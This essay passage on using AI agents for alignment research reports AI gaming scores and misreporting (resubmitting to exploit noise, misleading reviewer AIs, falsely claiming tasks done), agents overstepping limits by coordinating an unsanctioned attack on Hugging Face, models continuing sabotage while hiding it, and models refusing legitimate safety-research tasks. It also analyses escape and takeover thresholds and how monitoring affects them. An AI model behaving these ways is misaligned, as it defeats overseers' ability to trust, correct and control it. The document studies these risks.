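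The agents' methods held up fairly well on tests the agents had not seen. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents never knew about, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in nearly all the audits, in which another AI invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

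The report's appendices contain less favorable results. Chen and colleagues show that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities missed this because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well in the audits as the winner. Chen and colleagues looked at only four methods for each of two failures, but it seems that much of the later progress on the leaderboard did not make the model any more honest.

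They also ran a test closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples. This is more encouraging than the failed test in April, but the 65% comes from the same kind of audit the agent had been trying to improve on, and it covers only the ten chosen failures.

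A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. In ten, it built training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals (some attempts did more than one of these). Only the repeated submissions worked, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

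### When many cheap trials can replace judgment

Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that the volume of ideas might "compensate for a lack of 'taste'". Agents that can run many cheap experiments might find, by trying many ideas, what a researcher with good judgment would have picked at once.

Running many cheap trials can make up for weak ideas, up to a point. Suppose an expert's ideas work 25% of the time and an agent's work 1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the expert needs 11 trials and the agent needs 299, about 27 times as many. If each of the agent's trials costs a fortieth as much as the expert's, the agent's total cost is still lower.

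The August experiment directly tested whether human judgment adds anything in such a setting. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups ended up at about the same level. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because within about 20 attempts their methods were no more varied than those of other teams. But this doesn't show that the agents didn't need human judgment, because all of them began by reading a survey of the published literature, which is full of human judgment. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method used the same core mechanism.

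Volume alone was not enough, however. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents that worked from it did much worse. Many sensible-sounding ideas failed in practice, and agents committed to a list could not learn from the early failures. Agents did best when they could run a quick test, read the logs to see what had gone wrong, and change course. Feedback therefore replaced much of the foresight that a human expert would have needed. The agents still had to interpret the feedback, but recent models are good at that part of research judgment.

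Brute force needs a reliable test for success, and the test has to be more accurate when the judgment behind the ideas is worse. Suppose the test in the invented example never misses a good idea but passes one bad idea in twenty. The expert's 11 trials would produce about 2.8 real successes and 0.4 false ones, so 87% of the apparent successes would be real. The agent's 299 trials would produce 3 real successes and 15 false ones, so only 17% would be real.

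Experiments show how easily a test can fail in this way. When Chen and colleagues had a team improve a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two others it closed 2% and minus 12%, meaning the model got worse on the second. In a larger run that scored ten behaviours, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 points, while the best acceptable one reached 22. The higher-scoring model had become more reluctant to answer harmless requests, which is an easy way to look safe. The submission failed only because the researchers had anticipated this and added a check.

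The time and compute each trial takes matter as much as the quality of the test. Each attempt took half an hour on one chip, so running 150 of them was practical. If each attempt took a week, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks for the same search, and picking the right idea first would be valuable again. Chen and colleagues expect this problem with the more serious failures, which may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

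Both experiments measured progress with a score, and people had chosen the problem, built the tests and closed the loopholes. They show that trial and error can replace judgment about which method to try, at least when each trial is short. They offer little evidence about judging which problem is worth solving, and models did worse than people at that when asked to compare research proposals.

### Agents that miss the point of a task

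*Automated alignment runs are hard to study!*, a report by Arcadia Impact, is relevant to cases where the score is a poor guide to what the researchers want. It describes three runs in which small teams of Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours.

The worst of the three had the vaguest task. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude, and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, so they kept resubmitting it in the hope of a higher score. When the researchers told them to try something new, they altered some phrases and then went back to resubmitting. They did the same after the researchers changed the scoring, and again after the researchers gave them a draft that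 one researcher had been writing separately. That draft did not score highly. The same thing happened in a second run with a different model.

Arcadia Impact thinks the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score over the later ones. It also suspects that the task may have encouraged bad behaviour because it fixed the conclusion in advance.

In the best run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that further training would not remove. The official test was far too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost at once. They then designed harder tests of their own, improved their methods against those, and arrived at a correct and useful result. A repeat of the run went much the same way. Arcadia Impact attributes this to the agents being free to pursue the purpose of the task once they could no longer raise the score. The evidence comes from a single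 task, but it matters because Wen and colleagues consider designing good tests the new bottleneck. Current agents may have more of this skill than they show when they are trying to raise a score.

Better instructions can fix part of the problem. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), researchers told Claude Code only to improve the performance of published algorithms. It tried quite different approaches and changed strategy when one stopped producing improvements, but it left out routine checks that a careful researcher would make without being told. The researchers trace several of its weaknesses to their own instructions, which never mentioned such checks.

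The runs also show how the human share of the work can grow. Each run produced about 200 submissions in dense jargon that became harder to follow as the run went on. Reading 200 submissions at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, three times as long as the run itself, and people who skim them can miss a lot. In Arcadia Impact's remaining run, on teaching a model invented concepts, the researcher in charge thought all the agents had stayed focused, but one had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row to exploit noise in the score.

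### Two dates for the same assistant

If trials can replace judgment on some problems, the assistant in the earlier worked example becomes useful on those problems sooner than on others. In that example, coding reached human level in year 2, experiment design in year 4 and judgment in year 6, and each skill doubled every year. Suppose the number of trials grows in proportion to coding skill, and an assistant with a quarter of human judgment picks a good idea a quarter as often as a professional. In year 4, it runs four times as many trials as a professional with a quarter of the success rate, so it finds as many good ideas. On problems with a reliable score that is easy to compute, it matches a human researcher two years before its judgment does. On other problems, the laboratory still has to wait until year 6.

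Substitution therefore reduces the surplus when the assistant first becomes useful. Its recall is 16 times human level in year 4, compared with 64 times in year 6. But the laboratory would then be relying on an assistant whose judgment is far below a professional's, and which is productive only because its other skills are so strong. The laboratory could also use the assistant for AI research, which might bring the remaining skills to human level before year 6.

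Both dates will probably vary by field. Work on making AI more capable has many quick measures of success, while Anthropic describes the problems of alignment research as often much "fuzzier". Chen and colleagues worry that this difference will make alignment improve more slowly than capability. If they are right, strong skills will make up for weak judgment first in the research that makes AI more powerful, and only later in much of the research meant to keep it safe.

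## Which superhuman skills would make a research assistant dangerous?

An assistant that makes up for poor judgment with speed and persistence could also use those strengths to do harm. Leike was more worried about a model's skill at deception, persuasion and breaking security than about its knowledge of facts. He told Filan that developers can measure these skills and compare them with how much the model helps with alignment research. They would want a model that is good at research but not too good at the dangerous skills.

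The comparison would be simple if research and harm required entirely different skills, but several skills serve both.

| Skill | Use in alignment research | Use in causing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Finding and combining earlier work | Little by itself |
| Writing code | Building and running experiments | Building tools for an attack |
| Breaking security | Testing whether a laboratory can contain its models | Escaping, or stealing data |
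| Understanding deception | Designing tests that catch a dishonest model | Passing those tests dishonestly |
| Persuasion | Little | Winning over an employee |
| Long-range planning | Steering a series of projects | Carrying out a long operation that nobody discovers |

Persuasion is the easiest of the dangerous skills to do without, because a research assistant mostly needs to be clear and correct. Hacking is harder to separate from useful work. Only some alignment research requires it, but it draws on the same understanding of programs as ordinary coding, and coding is already one of AI's strongest skills.

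### Two thresholds

One can turn Leike's comparison into a test by asking whether a system becomes useful or dangerous first. A system is useful if it can take over a large part of alignment research. It is dangerous if it could do grave harm despite its developer's precautions, for example by escaping permanently. Both definitions describe what a system can do, so a system can be dangerous in this sense without ever harming anyone.

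Danger has a weakest skill too. There are usually several routes to grave harm, each requiring several skills, and a system needs only one complete route:

year dangerous = the earliest, over all routes, of the year in which the last skill on that route arrives

In the earlier worked example, the assistant was complete in year 6, when AI gained research judgment, the last skill it needed. Suppose that in year 3 AI also becomes able to break through a laboratory's security, in year 5 to talk an employee into helping it, and in year 8 to plan a long operation that nobody discovers. Breaking security and persuading an employee both require that kind of planning if the laboratory watches its systems closely, but breaking security is enough if nobody is watching.

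| Case | Useful | Dangerous | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close monitoring | Year 6 | Year 8 | Useful two years earlier |
| Close monitoring, but planning arrives together with research judgment | Year 6 | Year 6 | Both at once |
| No monitoring | Year 6 | Year 3 | Dangerous three years earlier |

With close monitoring, the laboratory has two years in which its assistant can do the research but can't do grave harm. Carlsmith, in the essay *AI for AI safety*, calls such a period a "sweet spot": AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken. Carlsmith doubts that people can count on having one, or on its lasting long. *Bounded AI might be viable* describes a similar "Goldilocks Zone" and assumes that systems inside it would have "spiked" profiles, high on some capabilities and low on others. On this view, unevenness is what makes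 safe help possible, as long as the spikes are in the right places. (Whether developers can choose where the spikes go is a separate problem.)

If planning and research judgment develop at the same time, AI systems could do grave harm as soon as they are good enough to do the research. The laboratory would then have to rely on the system not trying to do harm.

Without monitoring, the laboratory faces three years in which its systems are dangerous but can't yet do the research meant to make them safe. Trial and error would shorten this period only a little, since it made the assistant useful in year 4 on problems that can be scored quickly and reliably.

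The cases with and without monitoring differ only in the laboratory, so nobody can tell from a system's capability profile alone whether it is dangerous.

### Which threshold comes first?

Carlsmith expects AIs capable of causing a loss of control to also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. One reason is that an AI that had escaped human control and wanted to build more capable successors would have its own alignment problem, since it would have to make sure they shared its aims. Carlsmith concludes that someone would probably have had AIs able to do the research for at least some time before any loss of control.

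A commenter on the essay objected that a million fast-thinking AIs with the abilities of Stalin would probably be better placed to seize control than to do alignment research. The commenter added that a developer's safety measures could slow down the AIs doing research, while AIs attempting a takeover would ignore them.

Carlsmith accepted that AIs in some range of ability might be able to take over but not do top-level alignment research, at least if their plan did not require building more capable successors. He did not consider this the central case. In discussing the unequal terms, he distinguished two kinds of burden. AIs that want trustworthy successors have to do the work of making them trustworthy, just as people do. Restrictions that people impose do not bind AIs that have escaped, but the AIs have to escape first.

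The commenter's case is more plausible for an AI with uneven skills. A person who could outwit a large company's security staff and managers, as well as the government, could probably learn a research field too, but an AI might be far above human level at breaking security and persuading people while its research judgment is still poor. Carlsmith's point about successors doesn't rule this out, because an AI could put off the alignment problem until after it had taken control.

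Even if Carlsmith is right about the order, a laboratory may not benefit. An AI that can do top-level research could deliberately do it badly or hold back its best work. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with cases like these, where the ability exists but people fail to use it safely.

### Is alignment research a safe skill?

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (July 2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that alignment "isn't a narrow safe domain that can be isolated". It draws on general skills and knowledge, so an AI that does it at a human level could also do research on making AI more capable. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was aiming for a narrow range of ability. A less capable system would not be useful, and people could not align a more capable one and might not notice that it had passed the range. Mowshowitz also wasn't sure that "human-level" existed at all, because AI's strengths are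 so different from people's.

In the interview with Filan, Leike agreed that an automated alignment researcher could probably also work on making AI more capable. But he said that large training runs take months, during which the lab can use the system it has, and that nobody knew how many easy efficiency gains were left. He also argued that if automation helped both fields equally, alignment would gain more because it had far fewer researchers. The assumption of equal help is the weak point, because more of the work on making AI more capable can be scored quickly, which helps AI do well.

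Filan raised the related worry that the combination of skills an alignment researcher needs might be dangerous in itself. Such a researcher has to be creative, plan non-obvious steps towards a goal, and be very good at thinking about how AIs go wrong. Filan also asked whether a team that had managed to align an AI with these skills would have any problems left for it to solve.

Leike replied that the system would not need long-term goals. A laboratory could give it small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiments, and then combine the results. Filan pointed out that this conflicts with automating 99.9% of the work, because deciding what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the difficulty. Leike thought a prompt could supply the wider aims. In training, people could judge each suggestion as it came, without waiting years to see whether the project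 succeeded. This would probably produce a less capable researcher, but Leike considered that acceptable because the system only had to be useful to its own laboratory, not compete in a market.

Laboratories have since moved towards longer tasks. Chen and colleagues had agents work on alignment failures for up to 48 hours, using methods the agents chose themselves. This goes well beyond suggesting next steps for one paper, though it is still far from pursuing a goal for years.

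Skill at thinking about deception would be the hardest to leave out of an alignment research assistant. A commenter on a forum version of Mowshowitz's article said an automated alignment researcher would have to explore people's blind spots, deception, reward hacking, and ways for a model to hide its thoughts from researchers. The commenter thought it unwise to train an AI to think about these things, even as things to prevent. Another commenter replied that alignment research might need only human-level AI, while vastly superhuman AI would be needed for the alternative under discussion, which was to have AI perform feats of engineering that would stop dangerous projects. The lower level of ability might matter more than the risk of having the AI think about deception.

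Both points seem sound. An assistant that can design a good test for hidden sabotage must be able to imagine sabotage that a bad test would miss. This doesn't mean it will sabotage anything, but a laboratory that wants such tests can't also rely on the assistant being ignorant of deception.

### Speed and copies with merely human planning

Strengths that look harmless separately may be dangerous together. Suppose an assistant plans only as well as a competent professional, but a developer runs 1,000 copies, each ten times as fast as a person. If the work divides into independent parts, the copies can do what would take ten people a year in just under nine hours. If each step depends on the one before, extra copies don't help, and a year of one person's work still takes about five weeks.

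Copies also allow many attempts, which help most when failure costs nothing. Let a be the chance that one attempt succeeds and d the chance that people detect it and put a stop to everything. If the copies keep trying until one or the other happens, then

chance of success = a / (a + d)

With a at 1% and d at 5%, the chance of success is about 17%, however many copies there are. More copies only bring the outcome sooner. To raise that chance, the AI has to choose better attempts or hide them better, which takes judgment. But if nobody can notice the failures, d is zero and the AI will eventually succeed.

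An AI that asks an engineer for help risks being reported, but it can search a published design for flaws without that risk. Speed, recall and the ability to run many copies should therefore become dangerous first in work that an AI can do unobserved and check for itself.

Cryptography is work of this kind, and a result from July 2026 shows how far AI has come in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and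 mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the small HAWK-256 version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery put no one's data at risk, and the review exists to find such flaws. People have also broken candidates late in such contests, including SIKE, which took an hour to break on a laptop.

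Mythos relied heavily on these strengths. After an extensive literature search, several copies worked together. One copy considered the key idea but wrongly dismissed it as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. The post attributes the result to applying those tools much more thoroughly, which was enough to find what experts had missed without exceptional insight.

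A second result shows how much judgment people still supplied. Anthropic also had Mythos look for a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first it made no serious attempt, responding that improvement was impossible. Later it looked for easy attacks and proposed switching to a different cipher. Over three days, a researcher sent three messages telling it to keep to the target and aim for a publishable result. The resulting attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier one, though still completely impractical. The researcher contributed little cryptography but chose the problem and refused to give up on it.

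An AI that wanted to do harm would have to supply these itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR looked separately at means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed, given the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

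According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article on METR's findings, the agents lacked strategic judgment and reliability. If so, similar weaknesses limit both how dangerous an agent is and how well it does research. Choosing a promising research project and choosing a plan that will survive an investigation are different tasks, but both require predicting how a long course of action will turn out when early feedback is uninformative. A developer who improves an agent at the first task could unintentionally improve it at the second. That would bring the two thresholds closer together, as in the case where planning and research judgment develop together.

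METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Its assessment covers models from February and March, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest internal models can do in December.

### What 1,200 agents did to get a score

How dangerous an assistant is depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do. An assistant with every dangerous skill would be safe if it never used them against anyone's wishes, though honest mistakes in its research could still be a separate problem. A much weaker assistant could do harm if it used its few skills at every opportunity.

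An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the largest case so far of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

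The agents seem to have been after passing scores rather than power. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test. They tried to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it and pass anyway. METR concluded that this, rather than stealing answers, was the main motive for the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this was the most common reason agents recorded for joining. The agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

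In this report's terms, the agents were reward hacking as a group. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. One agent did much of the organising. When it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

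In 2023, a commenter on Mowshowitz's article argued that a misaligned human-level model would find it hard to lie to people or to coordinate lies across many copies of itself. The July incident undermines the claim about coordination. Hundreds of agents divided up work, passed on results and agreed on rules for cooperating, although nobody had set them up to do so. The incident is weaker evidence about lying to people. Agents falsified part of the record of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though every case METR saw was small in scale. But they were mostly trying to mislead the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

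The incident also involved breaking security, a skill that Leike had named and that the test was designed to measure, so it isn't purely a case of harmless strengths adding up to something dangerous. Speed, persistence and numbers made an already dangerous skill much more dangerous, even though the goal was only a good score on the test.

METR acknowledges that its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and lacked a small part of the relevant records. These gaps matter more for claims about motive than for the number of agents, because an AI's written reasoning may not reveal why it acts as it does.

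Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports a similar case on 28 July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In some runs, an agent went beyond what the institute had authorised even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks can't fully explain such behaviour. UK AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

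### Would an assistant sabotage safety research?

UK AISI has tested directly whether models undermine research on AI safety, which is different from cheating on a hacking test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants. Another AI model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's actions. The assistant's tasks included producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself and choosing a monitor for a model's behaviour. In each scenario it had chances to do the job badly on purpose. The researchers also varied whether the assistant was changing itself or another model.

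They found no sabotage in the four models they tested: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every run in it a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help, sometimes objecting that a model's self-preservation could be valid or that an AI should not take part in its own training. Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Overall, the models refused about as often when the work concerned another model as when it concerned themselves.

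An open refusal makes an assistant less useful, but it's safer than quiet sabotage because people know the work hasn't been done. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, covers a second round of tests in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of Opus 4.7. The round used 297 scenarios, according to UK AISI, and again found no unprompted sabotage. Refusals almost disappeared in the two newest models.

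The second round added a harder test. The researchers gave each model a record showing an assistant starting to sabotage a project, presented it as the model's own earlier work, and watched what the model did next.

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 (early version) | 0% |

When Mythos continued a record that contained reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning did not match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It usually reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. This is evidence that Mythos can deceive, but weak evidence that it tends to start deceiving on its own, because the researchers wrote the beginning of the record. The situation could still arise in practice if one model took over a task from another.

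The absence of unprompted sabotage is only partly reassuring, because all the models in the second round could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. The early version of Opus 4.7, the only model that never continued sabotage, also remarked unusually often, without prompting, that it might be in a test. It could have behaved well because it had no inclination to sabotage, because it suspected it was being observed, or both. Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident it wouldn't be caught, and their tests would probably miss that.

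The number of trials also limits what such tests can find. If 297 independent trials produce no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the test would have about a 3% chance of catching even one case. Yet if a laboratory ran 20,000 agents, each with a one in 10,000 chance of starting something harmful, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did. One may be enough, as in the July incident, when a single agent started the message board that most of the others then used. An AI company that runs many copies therefore needs a much lower rate of bad behaviour per copy than it would accept from a human employee, and a much larger test to confirm it.

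### Training a model to please its grader

The agents in the July incident went to great lengths to satisfy a scorer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether training produces this tendency. During reinforcement learning, a model could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to work out what the automatic grader rewards and do that, which the paper calls reward-seeking. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

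To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from the research group Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave copies of one model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers did not simply state these preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The difference between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader:

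gap = promises broken when the grader rewards completion − promises broken when the grader rewards honesty

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of one training run.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader in both conditions. It mostly broke its promise when it believed only the grader wanted it to, and mostly kept it when it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted it to finish the task instead. On average over 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences also influenced the model more as training went on, though this was clearer on some tests than others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement between two parties that were not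 graders, so the model was not just becoming easier to influence.

A second experiment linked the tendency to cheating. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and to a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

These figures come from a single run at one company, and the o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures don't show how the models that OpenAI releases behave. But the result matters for uneven skills because practice on scored tasks is a main reason AI is so strong at coding and mathematics. If the same practice makes models more attentive to their graders, the surplus and the tendency to cheat may grow together.

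A reward-seeking assistant could be very productive in research that has a sound and complete score. Højmark and colleagues expect trouble where the grader is flawed or absent. If the grader is flawed, the assistant pursues what looks correct over what is correct. If there is no grader, nothing ties the assistant's behaviour to what its developers want. If it has been pleasing graders only to protect another aim, such as avoiding changes to itself, it has no reason to continue once graders can no longer affect that aim.

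Reward-seeking also makes behavioral tests harder to trust. If a reward-seeking model believes a simulated laboratory is a test and expects the grader to reward honest work, it will work honestly there. UK AISI would then record no sabotage, the same result it would get from a model that shared its developers' aims.

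## Can people check the work of an assistant that surpasses them in some skills?

An assistant can produce wrong results without intending to mislead. Human researchers often do, and their colleagues catch many of the mistakes by reading the work, repeating the experiments and arguing about what the results mean. A laboratory that had somehow ruled out deliberate sabotage would still need to check its AI's work in these ways.

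Uneven skills make the assistant's work harder to check. It writes faster than people can read, and it may be weakest at the judgment needed to catch its own errors. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, for instance, a strong model seldom repeated an experiment before relying on the result.

The assistant's broad recall causes a different problem, because one report may draw on more fields than any reviewer knows. A laboratory can divide the report among specialists, but finding a mistake may require combining what two of them know. A statistician might approve a test that assumes independent samples, while the engineer who knows that all the samples came from one training run never reads the statistics. A commenter on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for UK AISI's alignment team, considered asking a different genius to vouch for each step of an alignment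 solution, but "wouldn't bet the world on it".

### More reports than anyone can read

An assistant can quickly produce more work than people can check. In an invented example, many copies of an assistant produce 200 research reports a week, and 5% of the reports contain a serious error. The laboratory's five reviewers each spend 30 hours a week checking reports. A careful review takes six hours, so together they can review 25 reports a week, and they catch 80% of the serious errors in those reports. The table compares this with a laboratory where people write 25 reports a week with the same error rate.

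| Arrangement | Serious errors a week | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write 25 reports, five reviewers check them all | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Assistant writes 200, five reviewers check 25 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Assistant writes 200, five reviewers skim them all and catch 30% of errors | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Assistant writes 200, forty reviewers check them all | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| The same, but reviewers catch only 40% of the assistant's errors | 10 | 4 | 6 |

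The reviewers in the second row work as hard and as well as those in the first, but they hardly make a difference. About 4.5% of the reports the laboratory accepts are still seriously wrong, compared with 1% when people write the reports. Even if the assistant made half as many errors, the laboratory would still miss 4.5 errors a week.

The laboratory could have another copy of the assistant pick out the 25 most suspicious reports. If these contained six of the ten errors, the reviewers would catch about five. But a second copy is likely to overlook the same things as the first.

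The share of errors that reviewers catch is the figure with the least evidence behind it. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a blind test in which safety researchers receive faulty AI outputs and try to find the flaws. If they miss fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to find complex ones. The post acknowledges that the design mostly doesn't work in its current form.

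### How sound pieces can add up to a false assurance

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from UK AISI, makes the most detailed case for worrying about honest mistakes. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Developers begin with agents they have confirmed are not scheming. These agents research how to make a slightly more capable successor safe. If the evidence for the successor's safety is good enough, the developers deploy it to work on the generation after it. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

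At every step, somebody has to turn the research into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. To justify deployment, the assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that of all the agents given a 1% risk, about one in a hundred should be scheming. The danger is an assessment that wrongly shows low risk. An accurate assessment that shows high risk is still useful, because it gives the developers a reason to stop.

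Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is unreliable. A task without a clear test can still be easy to supervise if people judge it well. For example, nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people reliably recognise one. They are less reliable at judging whether an experiment on a small model is informative about a much stronger one, and experienced safety researchers often disagree even about which of two projects is better.

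The two most important of these tasks are deciding what a measurement implies and combining many findings whose errors may be linked. The first is necessary because developers can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They rely instead on indirect signs, such as honesty tests or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and somebody has to judge how much these signs reveal about the model in question.

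People would make mistakes on both tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors will also be unlike any a person would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, and the name reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer looking for the usual flaws could easily miss that. As agents become more capable, they may rely on arguments that no person can follow. They may also start to design the measures of success themselves, and a flaw in one measure would affect every later study that used it.

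Uneven skills are only part of the reason an assistant's work is hard to check. An assistant that matched people exactly at every skill would still learn to please its reviewers, and its copies would still make the same mistakes as each other. Uneven skills add strange errors, a large volume of work, and arguments that reviewers can't follow.

Bowkis and colleagues offer some evidence that current models present bad work as good. When coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of cases. Both models are from earlier in 2026. People can catch most such behaviour fairly easily, as the paper acknowledges, so these figures are weak evidence about errors that people can't catch. It is plausible that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research, but nobody has measured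 this. Measuring it would require problems whose answers the experimenters know and the reviewers don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data.

### Ten papers and one assumption

An overall assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the ten are independent, the risk looks tiny. But if they all assume the same theory of how agents behave, an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

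In an example with invented numbers, each of ten papers reports a test that a safe agent passes 90% of the time and a scheming agent passes 30% of the time. Before the tests, people think the agent is as likely to be scheming as safe. The agent passes all ten. Each pass is three times as likely from a safe agent, so if the tests are independent, the odds that the agent is safe are 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

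Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming agent passes each test as often as a safe one. Then

chance that a safe agent passes all ten = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

chance that a scheming agent passes all ten = (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰) + (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.035

The odds that the agent is safe are now only about 10 to 1, which puts the probability of scheming at about 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 59,050 in the first calculation. Another ninety papers based on the same assumption would not change this. A reviewer could check each paper line by line and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in treating the papers as separate pieces of evidence.

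Varying the assumptions behind the tests helps much more than adding tests. If five of the ten tests depended on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption had a 10% chance of being false, the probability of scheming would fall to about 1 in 94. But copies of one model have the same weights and training, so a laboratory can more easily get a hundred papers from them than two unrelated ways of thinking. Human reviewers add shared biases of their own.

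In practice the links are harder to see than in this example. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them seem related. The links can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes doubtful at once. An assistant could reduce the problem by picking a few key papers for people to combine, but then people have to trust its judgment about which papers matter.

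### When the decisive test is too dangerous to run

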